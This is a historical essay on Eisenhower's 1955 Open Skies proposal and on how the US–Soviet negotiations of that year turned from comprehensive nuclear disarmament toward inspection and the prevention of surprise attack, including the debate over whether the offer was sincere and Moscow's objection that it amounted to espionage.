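# Open Skies and the 1955 turn from nuclear disarmament to preventing surprise attack

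## What were the disarmament talks trying to achieve before July 1955?

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at a summit meeting in Geneva on 21 July 1955. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet government rejected it. By then, diplomats had been negotiating for years over a comprehensive treaty that would shrink the armies of the great powers and abolish nuclear weapons, with international inspectors to check compliance. After 1955, negotiators gave that goal less priority and gave more to inspection and preventing surprise attack. To judge whether Open Skies had much to do with this change, one first has to know what the negotiators wanted and how close they had come to it by the spring of 1955.

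### The five negotiators

The United Nations General Assembly created a Disarmament Commission in January 1952. In the spring of 1954 the Commission passed the hard bargaining to a Subcommittee of five governments: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe the Subcommittee as the basic forum for negotiation until 1957. The five met behind closed doors but understood that the verbatim record would eventually become public, so delegates could speak with some freedom but still had to consider how their words would read in print. The Soviet Union faced four Western allies, and Communist China had no seat, although the plans proposed to limit its army.

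The Subcommittee first met in New York on 23 April 1954, then held 19 meetings at Lancaster House in London between 13 May and 22 June, according to the United Nations record of the session. It reached no agreement, and that November the General Assembly voted unanimously for another attempt. According to a later United Nations report, the resolution asked for co-ordinated proposals that could go into a draft international disarmament convention. The Assembly wanted a single treaty covering both conventional forces and nuclear weapons. The five governments resumed talks in London on 25 February 1955.

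### Four terms

Diplomats of the 1950s used the word "disarmament" for nearly everything they discussed, which can make the record confusing. *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) separates two ideas that the word covered. Disarmament, in the strict sense, means measures that significantly lower the level of arms, such as a treaty cutting the Soviet army to 1.5 million men. Arms control means steps that make war less likely, especially war by accident or miscalculation, or less terrible if it happens. An example is the "hot line" of 1963, a direct communications link that let Washington and Moscow reach each other quickly in a crisis without requiring either to give up weapons.

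Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. For example, an inspector might visit a barracks and count the soldiers. If the count is 2,000 too high, someone has to decide whether the government is cheating or its paperwork is late.

A surprise attack is a sudden first blow meant to destroy the other side's forces before they can be used, such as Japan's raid on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Preventing such an attack is a separate problem from reducing armaments. A government could obey every limit in a disarmament treaty and still strike first with the weapons the treaty allowed, and two governments could make a surprise attack much harder to prepare in secret without giving up any weapons.

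### What a comprehensive plan contained

The plans under discussion in early 1955 were all based on a memorandum that Britain and France had submitted on 11 June 1954. It combined limits on conventional forces (soldiers, tanks, ships and so on) with a ban on nuclear weapons, both supervised by an international inspectorate, which the documents call the "control organ". The program would start with a freeze on military manpower and spending, followed by two stages of conventional reductions. The negotiators disagreed about how large the cuts should be, where in the sequence the nuclear ban should come, and what the inspectors could do.

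The Soviet delegation first asked each of the five great powers to cut its army by one third, which would have left the ratios between the armies unchanged. The Western governments wanted fixed ceilings, which would have required the largest cuts from the countries with the largest armies. They proposed limits of between 1 and 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France.

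The timing of the nuclear ban was harder to settle, because each side feared a period in which it had given up its own strength and the other had not. American officials regarded their nuclear stockpile as the counterweight to the Soviet Union's mass armies. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 806th Meeting* (1955), Percy Spender of Australia explained the Western fear that a one-third cut in forces, together with an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons, would have given the Soviet Union a perpetual advantage and removed the West's main protection. The Anglo-French plan therefore put nuclear disarmament last, after all the conventional reductions. Soviet delegates objected to the delay and asked for the ban at the start of the second stage. On 19 April 1955 Britain and France proposed a compromise in which nuclear disarmament would begin once three-quarters of the conventional cuts were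 complete. Clemens and Griffiths point out that the United States and Canada withheld their approval until they had seen the Soviet response.

The Soviet position also shifted during these months. In September 1954 Andrei Vyshinsky had told the General Assembly that his government would negotiate on the basis of the Anglo-French plan, which meant dropping its old demand for an immediate and unconditional nuclear ban. In February 1955 the Soviet news agency TASS revived much the same demand, but by mid-March the Soviet delegation had returned to the staged approach. The table compares the two sides' positions from March until the Soviet government changed its position on 10 May. It follows a comparison that Clemens and Griffiths drew up from the Subcommittee's papers.

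| Issue | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Fixed ceilings for the five great powers | A one-third cut by all five |
| Nuclear weapons | Abolition after the conventional cuts; Britain and France later offered to begin at 75 per cent | Abolition at the start of the second stage |
| Control organ | One body whose powers grow as the program advances | A temporary body for conventional forces, then a permanent one for nuclear weapons |
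| Moving to the next stage | Depends on a report from the control organ, with only tentative deadlines | Follows a fixed timetable of 6 to 12 months per stage |
| Access for inspectors | Wherever they need to go to do their work | Establishments that the parties specify as subject to control |

The provisions in the last two rows determine who has the final word. Under the Western scheme, inspectors could hold up the whole program by reporting that they were not ready or that somebody had not finished the previous stage. Under the Soviet timetable, the next stage would begin on its set date regardless. Both access clauses used the phrase "unrestricted access", but one let inspectors go wherever the job required, while the other covered only specified establishments, so inspectors could not follow a suspicion into an unlisted warehouse.

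### Hydrogen bombs and long-range bombers

Nuclear weapons became far more powerful while the diplomats argued over army sizes. The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses an atomic explosion to trigger a much larger one, and the device that the United States tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954 released the equivalent of about 15 million tons. Time's *The Atom*, an article from that spring, reported a guess by scientific commentators that any country with a small supply of atomic bombs might soon turn each into a trigger and multiply its power a thousandfold, easily and cheaply. The article also said that the new bomb had strengthened every reason Western governments already had for proposing talks. Public alarm also grew. In February 1955 the Federation of American Scientists, which grew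 out of the wartime atomic project, reported growing demands that governments at least control hydrogen bomb testing if they could not control the bomb itself.

Aircraft could now carry such weapons from one continent to another. The Soviet Union had displayed a long-range jet bomber, the M-4, over Moscow in May 1954, and the first B-52s joined American squadrons in June 1955. A land invasion gives some warning because armies have to assemble and bring up supplies, but bombers can take off from their ordinary bases and arrive within hours. If they caught the other side's bombers on the ground, they might destroy its means of retaliation along with its cities. A government that feared this had a reason to strike early in a crisis.

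The comprehensive plans would have done little about that danger in the short run. They dealt with soldiers first and nuclear weapons near the end, so both sides would have kept their nuclear forces for most of the transition. In the United Nations debate of December 1955, Spender raised the related problem that a state might still concentrate its forces during the first stage without the control organ's knowledge.

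### Why nobody could account for the bombs already made

The last stage of the plan, eliminating nuclear weapons, posed a worse difficulty. Nuclear weapons require fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Inspectors who are present when a factory makes this material can measure what goes in and what comes out. But by 1955 the United States had been making it for more than a decade, and the Soviet Union for several years, without foreign inspectors present.

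An inspectorate would have had to reconstruct that past production from records of how much uranium went into the plant, how long each reactor ran and at what power, and how much material stuck in the pipes or left with the waste. Each of these figures carries some error, even where the records were kept honestly, and a government that wanted to hide something could alter them. Searching the country would not settle the matter either, because plutonium is easier to hide than an army, which needs barracks. The plutonium in a bomb weighs only a few kilograms and can sit in almost any building.

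The American delegation told the Subcommittee in March 1955 that, because past production was hard to account for, it was doubtful whether any foreseeable plan could guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Spender said much the same to the United Nations in December. An effective control organ would have to keep a rigorous account of stockpiles and production, but nobody had yet devised an inspection method that could discover how much material a country had already made.

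A small calculation shows why this mattered so much. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real stockpile. Imagine that a country's records show enough fissile material for 1,000 bombs, and that the records could be wrong by 10 per cent. Then:

1,000 × 0.10 = 100 bombs unaccounted for.

If a country hands over material for 1,000 bombs and inspectors account for every item, there may still be enough left for another 100. The inspectors cannot tell whether that material exists or the gap is a bookkeeping error. A better inspectorate might reduce the error to 2 per cent, which would still leave enough for 20 bombs.

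An error of 100 bombs in the records becomes more dangerous as disarmament proceeds, and is most dangerous at complete abolition. While both rivals hold 1,000 bombs, an extra 100 on one side changes little, but once both have officially reached zero, the same 100 would give their owner a nuclear monopoly. Even a handful of hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy several cities.

Stopping new production was easier, but Spender warned the same meeting that countries could use future nuclear power stations to make explosives with little or no alteration. He said a disarmament plan would therefore have to treat practically all atomic energy installations as potential military ones.

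### The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation proposed a new plan for reductions in two one-year stages, down to the ceilings that the West had proposed. The prohibition of nuclear weapons would begin when three-quarters of the conventional cuts were complete, and one control organ with expanding powers would supervise the program. In the first stage the nuclear states would also stop testing, and inspectors would take up fixed posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against a surprise attack. The Press (1955), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the plan's political demands included the withdrawal of the four occupying powers from Germany and the dismantling of military bases on foreign soil. In a separate section on control, the Soviet government conceded that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international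 control" for making atomic and hydrogen bombs in secret.

The concessions were large. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said on the day they were made that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". Anthony Nutting, the British minister on the Subcommittee, reviewed the concessions in the House of Commons on 13 June and called the change of attitude an important step forward, according to Hansard (1955), the official record of Parliament. Some of the agreement lasted, at least on paper. In December, at the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955), the Yugoslav delegate still counted the general acceptance of force ceilings among the year's positive results.

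The plan called for complete nuclear disarmament, but it also stated that inspection could not rule out secret weapons. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said the following day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." Clemens and Griffiths see two attempts to solve this problem. The political settlements were supposed to reduce distrust, and the control posts were supposed to reduce the fear of sudden attack. States might then either accept fuller inspection or feel less need for it. The Soviet government never promised to accept fuller inspection, and feeling less need for it depended on goodwill that did not yet exist.

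The control posts were also unsuited to checking disarmament. An inspector at a railway junction might notice forty trains of tanks heading west, but would not learn whether the army had discharged half a million men or whether a factory had stopped making guns. In the United Nations debate that December, Nutting's main complaint was that the Soviet proposals did not provide for inspectors in barracks, depots and armaments factories, which he said were needed to verify the cuts. He also doubted that the posts would detect preparations for a surprise attack. The posts were an arms control measure inside a disarmament plan, and even if they had worked perfectly, the plan would still have needed a separate system of verification.

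The Subcommittee had little time to work on any of this. The Western governments moved to adjourn, and the talks stopped on 18 May over the protest of the Soviet delegation, which wanted to prepare for an agreement at the coming summit. By the time the talks resumed on 29 August, Eisenhower had made his Open Skies offer in Geneva. A week after they resumed, the United States placed a "reservation" on all its earlier disarmament positions.

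## Where did Open Skies come from, and what did Eisenhower propose?

Eisenhower made his offer ten weeks after the Soviet plan of 10 May, but his advisers had been working on parts of the American proposal since the winter. Several groups in Washington studied inspection and surprise attack during the first half of 1955, sometimes in competition. Eisenhower probably decided to make the proposal only after he arrived in Geneva.

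### The Killian panel and the fate of Carthage

In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Eisenhower a secret report on how the United States could meet the threat of a surprise attack. The panel had drawn up a timetable of how American military strength would change relative to the Soviet Union's. That August the National Security Council, the president's forum for defense and foreign policy, reviewed the recommendations. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), members considered the safety of the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would carry out American retaliation, so vital that they asked the Defense Department to brief them on how exposed it was. They also wanted to know how officials would reach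 a decision after a warning of approaching bombers, especially if the enemy jammed their communications.

Harold Stassen, by then Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, applied the timetable to diplomacy, telling the Council that the panel expected Soviet leaders to be easier to deal with while they knew they were the weaker side. Eisenhower said this was what people meant by negotiating from strength. The time for such negotiation looked short because the panel members who had reconsidered the timetable's second period agreed unanimously that it might end nearer the end of 1958 than in 1960, and estimates of Soviet bombers and other means of delivery had risen since the report.

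Four days before the date on Killian's report, Eisenhower had told the Council why he distrusted disarmament agreements, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Before the atomic bomb, he said, American industry was so much stronger than anyone else's that no enemy could expect to destroy the country. Nuclear weapons had taken that safety away. He would therefore have agreed to abolish them, even if nobody gave up a single tank, provided someone could show him a foolproof way to eliminate them and keep them abolished. He no longer believed such a system was possible, so he had gone back to the official American position, which linked nuclear and conventional reductions. He added that the subject always made him think of Carthage, whose citizens surrendered their arms, trusting Roman promises, and were immediately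 attacked by the legions.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that doing nothing while waiting for a perfect system also carried grave risks. His department wanted to study limited first steps, such as an inspected halt to the production of nuclear fuels. The Defense Department preferred to hold out for a comprehensive plan under a strong control organ. The Council did not choose between them but recommended that the president appoint one person to review the whole policy full-time. Eisenhower was enthusiastic, saying that disarmament ought to occupy "some one exceptional brain" exclusively. Until the review was over, American delegates would keep supporting the existing Western plan but avoid commitments that might interfere with later proposals. The review was still under way throughout the London talks that spring, so the delegates defended the existing plan there.

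### Stassen's inspection plan

Eisenhower gave the job to Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota who had run against him for the Republican nomination in 1952. Stassen took office on 19 March, according to the Eisenhower Library, and held the post for almost three years. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of nuclear diplomacy for the research organization CNA, calls him a puzzling choice and his plan "ambitious but naïve". That seems a little harsh, because much of what Eisenhower said in Geneva was already in the plan.

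Stassen and his staff presented their first report to the Council on 26 May. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that he wanted the United States to stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. Instead, the two powers would stop increasing their means of delivery, such as bombers and missiles, and inspectors would watch for preparations for a surprise attack. Each government would have to report flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance. A large, unreported force of bombers in the air would then be a good indication of hostile intentions, even if inspectors did not know the crews' orders. The plan also included aerial inspection and photography.

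The first phase would apply only to the United States and the Soviet Union and would last five or perhaps ten years. Vice President Richard Nixon objected that the arrangement would eventually have to include Communist China, which the United States did not recognize. Stassen thought this could wait because the United States would keep its large nuclear arsenal throughout the first phase, so it need not worry much if the Soviet Union smuggled a few bombs to the Chinese. He dealt with the problem of secret stockpiles in the same way, since his plan did not bring either side close to abolishing its bombs.

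Eisenhower agreed that a ban on nuclear weapons had little chance of removing the danger. He wanted more attention to the aircraft, submarines and missiles that would carry them, and he suggested that an international commission should be able to set up radar stations in any country. He also worried about leaks. If the Soviet government learned what Washington was considering, he said, it would treat those ideas as a starting point and press for further concessions.

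The rest of the scheme was much larger. According to McDonnell's study, an international armaments commission would oversee a leveling-off of all arms production and a stockpile of fissile material for peaceful use. The departments spent June studying the plan. The State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* lists memoranda by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense and Dulles from the weeks before the Council returned to the subject on 30 June. Stassen was still refining his plan and consulting allies as the summit approached.

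### Rockefeller's panel at Quantico

Meanwhile Nelson Rockefeller, another of Eisenhower's special assistants, had gathered a group of his own. Eleven specialists from government, universities and research institutes met for six days at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, chaired by the economist Walt Rostow. They focused on psychological and political strategy more than disarmament. According to McDonnell, they looked for ways to exploit the weaknesses of the Communist bloc before the summit. Rostow's letter to Rockefeller on 10 June included a proposal for an international convention that would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes.

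Corso (1955), a lieutenant colonel who had read the panel's work, criticized it in a two-page memorandum, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*. He complained that the panel's unrealistic proposals cancelled out its good suggestions, and he called its assumption that Soviet leaders were acting out of fear of American strength an illusion. Stassen found a similar assumption in Killian's timetable. Corso also thought that a free exchange of information was impossible in a Communist society, and that nobody could build arms control on trust with a government that broke its treaties.

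Historians and officials have disagreed about who deserves credit for Open Skies. McDonnell traces the idea to Quantico, and Rostow later did too, but a caption in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *President Eisenhower and Harold Stassen* names Stassen as largely responsible for drafting the proposal. Both claims have some merit. The Quantico group turned overflight into a simple offer that a president could announce at a summit, but its convention covered every country and went beyond military matters. Stassen's plan instead paired the United States with the Soviet Union and made warning of surprise attack the main purpose.

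### Breakfast and lunch on 20 July

The summit opened on 18 July. *70 years of the Geneva Summit*, an account by Dodis, the Swiss center for diplomatic documents, lists the leaders as Eisenhower, Bulganin, and the British and French prime ministers, Anthony Eden and Edgar Faure. Dulles did not expect them to conclude anything. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President* (1955) records that two days before the summit he advised Eisenhower to remind Eden and Faure that they had come to look for "approaches" to difficult problems, not to settle matters of substance.

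On 20 July Eisenhower and Dulles had breakfast with Eden and Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary. Macmillan warned that the Soviet slogan "Ban the Bomb" would appeal to world opinion, and the group agreed that the best reply was to attack the weakness of Soviet inspection proposals. They then discussed a trial inspection in Europe. One version would have let Western inspectors into East Germany and the other Soviet satellites, and Eastern inspectors into the NATO countries, but excluded the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States.

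Eisenhower was ready to go much further. He said he would accept a plan that covered all American installations, and would even agree to mutual overflights of the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast* (1955), he did not feel there would be "anything lost to us", because the Russians already knew where most American installations were. He gave the example of the Smyth report, the American government's published history of the atomic bomb project, and called its plan of the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State a perfect bomber's map. When Dulles worried about foreign aircraft appearing during military exercises, Eisenhower said he would just as soon let the Russians watch those too.

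Stassen and Rockefeller reached Geneva from Paris at nine o'clock, half an hour after the breakfast was due to begin. Eisenhower evidently brought up overflights without needing either of them there.

At 12:30 Eisenhower had lunch with Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, whom he had known since they worked together in occupied Berlin. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, took notes. Eisenhower told Zhukov that inspection could not find everything. If the United States wanted to hide 500 atomic bombs, no inspector would discover them, and the Soviet Union could do the same. But airfields, long-range bombers and missile factories were too large to hide, and he asked whether inspecting them would be politically possible in the Soviet Union. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Luncheon* (1955), Zhukov said that it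 would be "entirely possible" and that he agreed in principle, though the details would need study.

Zhukov and Eisenhower agreed less than this suggests. Zhukov kept returning to reducing forces and abolishing nuclear weapons, which he called the main thing. Eisenhower replied that they first had to show that inspection worked. He proposed starting in central Europe, where experts could agree on the size of the opposing forces and inspectors could check that both sides kept to the limits, without trying to locate every weapon, but Zhukov wanted reductions everywhere. Both men feared nuclear war, and Eisenhower said that the fallout from 200 hydrogen bombs might destroy whole nations. Zhukov thought this danger was a reason for governments to abolish the weapons, but Eisenhower thought they would first need some reason to believe each other.

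That evening, according to McDonnell, Stassen gave the president draft remarks for the next day. Eisenhower was about to offer a specific arrangement at a conference that Dulles had meant for discussing general approaches.

### The speech of 21 July

Eisenhower (1955) began his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* by saying that the United States had disarmed rapidly after the Second World War and then discovered that it had gone too far. His thoughts about Carthage must have influenced this recollection. He said the United States was willing to reduce its arms again, but only under an agreement with adequate inspection and reporting for every part of it. He thought disarmament without such inspection increased the danger of war.

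He then said that his government had found no scientific or other method of making certain that nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and that as far as he knew, no other government had either. His government also could not be certain how much a country really spent on its armed forces. Studies of both problems were continuing. He concluded that many earlier disarmament proposals were "more sweeping than can be insured by effective inspection", a description that fitted both the Western and the Soviet plans of that spring. The Soviet delegation had conceded much the same point about nuclear weapons on 10 May.

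Eisenhower next addressed the Soviet delegates directly and proposed an arrangement between their two countries, to begin immediately. Each would give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", from one end of its territory to the other, and provide facilities for the other to photograph that territory from the air. The visitors could take all the pictures they chose and carry them home to study. This would show the world that the two governments were guarding against a great surprise attack.

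The two halves of the offer would have supported each other. A government could leave things off its blueprint, and photographs alone would show an analyst thousands of buildings and runways with little indication of what they were for. With both, the analyst could look for an airfield that appeared in the photographs but not in the blueprint, and ask the other government to explain it. The plan was a way to watch the large installations from which an attack would have to come, but it would not have helped to find the 500 bombs Eisenhower had mentioned at lunch.

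He told the delegates that the exchange "would be but a beginning" and would make a comprehensive system of inspection and disarmament easier to reach. He wanted the four governments to instruct their representatives on the United Nations Subcommittee to prioritize inspection and reporting, perhaps testing the methods step by step. Once a system had proved effective, the United States would reduce its arms along with everyone else "to the extent that the system will provide assured results".

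That last condition limited reductions to those that inspectors were able to check, whereas under the Anglo-French plan for a comprehensive treaty, diplomats would first agree on the reductions and inspectors would then check them. Suppose aerial photographs let each side count the other's heavy bombers to within a dozen but gave no idea how many nuclear bombs it had stored. The two governments could then agree to scrap several hundred bombers, but they could not agree to abolish the bombs until somebody found a way to detect them. Eisenhower never said that he had given up on nuclear disarmament, but he had made it depend on a method of detection that scientists had not found.

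Eisenhower's speech left most of the practical questions open, including how many flights there would be, who would control them, and whether they would extend to American bases in allied countries. As he finished, a thunderstorm cut off the lights in the hall, and he joked that he hadn't known he would have that effect. According to *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (Bohlen, 1955), about an hour later Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, dismissed the plan as little more than a means of gathering intelligence, and Eisenhower answered that he was trying to outline a first concrete step against fear and suspicion.

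### From the speech to a working plan

Back in Washington on 28 July, the Council considered how to follow up. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) suggests that much remained to be worked out. Senator William Knowland, a Republican, feared that hundreds of Soviet aircraft would arrive over the United States on "peaceful" reconnaissance and drop nuclear bombs at the same moment. Dulles said that the plan might need relatively few planes. Stassen, whose staff had begun drafting the details, wanted to make clear that the blueprints would not include nuclear weapon designs, and Eisenhower said that of course they would not.

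The United States submitted an outline plan to the Subcommittee on 30 August, the day after the talks resumed. It defined a blueprint as the identity, strength, command structure and location of each country's main land, sea and air forces, and a list of its military plants and installations. Each country would use its own aircraft for reconnaissance, and personnel from the country being inspected could be on board. The plan still covered only the United States and the Soviet Union.

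McDonnell argues that cheating on the flights would have been very easy to detect. A government could break its promise only by refusing a flight plan or denying the visiting aircraft the use of an airfield, and the other side would know at once and could do the same in return. This is true of the flights, but it would have been harder to establish whether a blueprint was complete. For that, the inspecting country would have had to rely on what its cameras could see.

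The Soviet government did not accept the outline, and in October the Americans widened their offer twice. On 7 October they proposed extending aerial inspection to other countries, which would have brought in American bases overseas. The original plan would have let Soviet crews photograph bomber bases in Nebraska but not in Britain. On 11 October Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin that he would accept the Soviet control posts if Bulganin also accepted Open Skies. He had made much the same offer to Khrushchev at the buffet in Geneva.

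### Did Eisenhower want a yes?

Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower meant the proposal seriously. In *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, Marc Trachtenberg thinks that on the whole he did not. In his account, Eisenhower's defense policy assumed that the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons, and hard enough to prevent a massive reply, which required a large American lead. Soviet leaders would never sign an agreement that fixed them in second place, so serious nuclear arms control was out of reach, and officials who understood this made proposals mainly to satisfy world opinion.

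Trachtenberg considers Open Skies one of these. He quotes Eisenhower as saying that the idea was to propose something "that we can do in our own advantage", and that overflights would benefit the Americans more because they knew so little about Soviet installations. According to Trachtenberg, American officials assumed that Moscow would probably refuse. He adds that General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Strategic Air Command, doubted that overflights would even prevent a surprise attack.

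The remarks about advantage are good evidence that the offer was lopsided, but weaker evidence that Eisenhower wanted the Soviets to refuse it. A government that expects to gain more than its rival from a bargain has good reason to hope the rival accepts. This applies even to Trachtenberg's argument about war plans. Open Skies would have shown American planners where the Soviet bombers were without requiring the United States to give up any of its own. Photographs of Soviet airfields would have been very useful for the plan Eisenhower agreed to in the Council on 4 August, two weeks after the speech, which was to knock out the Soviet bomber force first in a war.

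The evidence that officials expected a refusal also comes partly from after the Soviet answer was known. Trachtenberg cites some sources from the summit itself, but the one he stresses most is a May 1957 conversation between Dulles and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and another is a February 1960 Council meeting.

Other scholars have taken Eisenhower at his word. Trachtenberg recommends a 1987 dissertation by Charles Appleby as the best study of the subject, although Appleby takes Eisenhower's arms control policy much more seriously than Trachtenberg does. McDonnell names the historian David Tal among those who believe the president was sincere about Open Skies.

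The secret Council meeting of 28 July gives this view some support, because nobody there had to put on a show for the Russians. Dulles, whose interest in arms control Trachtenberg regards as essentially a matter of public relations, urged his colleagues not to treat the proposal as "a propaganda stunt". He wanted to send Moscow a detailed note and wait at least a month before criticizing it for failing to accept. Eisenhower suggested adopting some of the Soviet inspection proposals if that would help. He also said that when Khrushchev complained in Geneva about people who made offers for propaganda, knowing the other side would turn them down, he had looked Khrushchev in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal."

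But they were also thinking about propaganda. At the same meeting, Dulles considered the summit a success because it had put the Soviet Union on the defensive. He was relieved that his delegation had kept the Soviet-proposed ban on nuclear weapons out of the final directive without the public noticing. Eisenhower said the purpose of going to Geneva had been to correct a false picture of the United States.

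McDonnell concludes that Eisenhower had both aims at once, which fits the records better than either of the simpler accounts. If the Soviet government accepted, the Americans would gain valuable information and perhaps a safer relationship. If it refused, it would look like the obstacle to peace. McDonnell thinks that Eisenhower would have kept his side of the bargain, but that he damaged his chances by surprising the Soviet delegation with the offer in public.

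One piece of McDonnell's evidence is weaker. At lunch, Eisenhower asked Zhukov about inspection without mentioning overflights. McDonnell suspects he wanted Soviet approval of inspection in principle before announcing a version that Moscow would dislike, but admits that Eisenhower never explained himself. Although Eisenhower had talked about overflights with the British only four hours earlier, he may not have made up his mind, since Stassen did not hand him the draft until that evening.

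Public pressure could also be a way to get Moscow to agree. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, published while the offer was still open, described the American purpose as "maximum moral pressure on the Russians" and compared it with Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for an international pool of nuclear material for civilian use. Moscow had greeted that plan with abuse, but after nearly two years of American persuasion, the Soviet government announced during the week of the Geneva summit that it would join the agency Eisenhower had proposed.

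## Why did Moscow call it espionage, and was it right?

Khrushchev rejected Open Skies about an hour after Eisenhower announced it, and the Soviet government kept rejecting it for years. In May 1960 Soviet Weekly (1960), a Soviet magazine for British readers, was still describing it as a plan that served American intelligence. Soviet officials also objected that the plan left out American bases abroad and would not eliminate a single weapon. In October 1955 the Americans tried to address the complaint about bases by widening the plan. No amendment could remove the objection about spying, because any photograph of an airfield would be useful to someone who wanted to bomb it.

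### From the buffet to the letter of February 1956

Bulganin chaired the conference on 21 July and told the delegates that his government would study Eisenhower's proposal. At the buffet afterwards, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin. According to Bohlen, Khrushchev said that overflights would merely let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. He also said that the way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments, whereas Eisenhower's plan would leave them unchanged and even allow an increase.

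Accounts differ on whether Khrushchev accused Eisenhower of bad faith. Bohlen, who was present and wrote up the conversation, recorded that Khrushchev called the president sincere. A week later, according to the State Department, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and primarily a propaganda move. Bohlen's version is probably more accurate, at least about the tone.

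Zhukov then joined the group and said that, as a military man, he agreed with Khrushchev. McDonnell treats this as a reversal of what Zhukov had said about inspection at lunch the day before, but notes that his position probably left him little choice. The reversal was smaller than it looks, because Eisenhower had not mentioned aircraft at the lunch. Zhukov was still more interested in cutting forces when he paid a farewell visit on 23 July and asked why Eisenhower had not responded to the Soviet plan of 10 May. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation at the President’s Villa, Geneva* (1955), Eisenhower replied that he had not had time to consult the other countries involved. He added that both governments seemed to agree that nobody had a sure way to inspect stockpiles of atomic weapons.

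At the buffet Eisenhower had tried to win Zhukov over by saying that during the war he would have given many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev both answered that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower meant that the same knowledge would be reassuring in peacetime, but his example was unfortunate, because a wartime commander wants such photographs so that he can attack.

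The official answer came on 4 August, in a mild speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. Bulganin (1955), in *Итоги Женевского совещания Глав Правительств четырех держав* ("Results of the Geneva Conference of the Heads of Government of the Four Powers"), called the summit a turning point in relations between the four countries. He also dwelt on the arms race, noting that American military spending had grown more than three and a half times since 1948. He argued that both countries were so large that anyone who wanted to could hide something from aerial photography. He objected, too, that the plan covered only American and Soviet territory, leaving out forces and installations in other states.

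Bulganin expanded on both points in his letter to Eisenhower of 19 September. He did not object in principle to exchanging military information at some stage, provided that other states took part. But he thought aerial photography without any reduction in armaments might even do harm by making people less vigilant while the arms race went on. Eisenhower had a heart attack five days later. He replied on 11 October, in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (Eisenhower, 1955), that Bulganin had raised "a good many questions", which would have to wait until Eisenhower's doctors let him do more.

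By then the Americans had offered to include their overseas bases. If those had been the main obstacle, the offer should have made the Soviet government much more interested, but its position changed only slightly. Eisenhower wanted aerial photography to come before disarmament. On 10 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, said that Moscow could consider it as one form of control, but only at the concluding stage of a program that reduced armaments and banned atomic weapons.

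On 1 February 1956 Bulganin refused again, and also argued that aerial photographs would fuel the arms race. If photographs showed American generals that their neighbor had more airfields, he wrote to Eisenhower, they would order more of their own, and Soviet generals would do the same.

### What the cameras would have added

The Soviet government knew a great deal about American bases. It could buy maps, read newspapers and congressional hearings, and have its diplomats drive around the country. The Americans knew much less about the Soviet Union. McDonnell notes that their aircraft could fly along the Soviet border, collecting radio emissions and taking photographs at an angle, but these flights showed little of the interior. Intelligence officers studied the interior using captured German photographs from the war and interviews with returning prisoners. The German photographs were more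 than ten years old, and few of them covered the country beyond the Urals.

American officials had studied this imbalance well before Geneva. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), a study of why governments so seldom agree to limit arms, cites a 1951 CIA report on who would benefit from mutual inspection. According to the study's appendix, the CIA expected inspectors on each side to pick up "collateral" information on matters such as training, maintenance and the economy, and thought the United States would gain relatively more of it because the Soviet system was so closed. But it thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. Open Skies offered the Soviet side little of that, because an aircraft can photograph only the roof of a weapons laboratory and the blueprints would have left out weapon designs.

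Turning photographs into a target list takes some measuring. Suppose that a camera with a focal length of 60 centimeters photographs an airfield from a height of 12,000 meters. The scale of the picture is the focal length divided by the height:

0.6 m ÷ 12,000 m = 1 ÷ 20,000.

On film with a scale of 1:20,000, a runway that measures 15 centimeters is 3 kilometers long, which is enough for a heavy bomber. By viewing overlapping pictures in pairs, an interpreter can also see height, which helps to tell a fuel tank from a concrete pad. He finds the airfield's position by measuring from a river bend or railway junction with known coordinates. A war planner can then choose an aiming point, a weapon and a route that avoids the antiaircraft guns shown in the same pictures.

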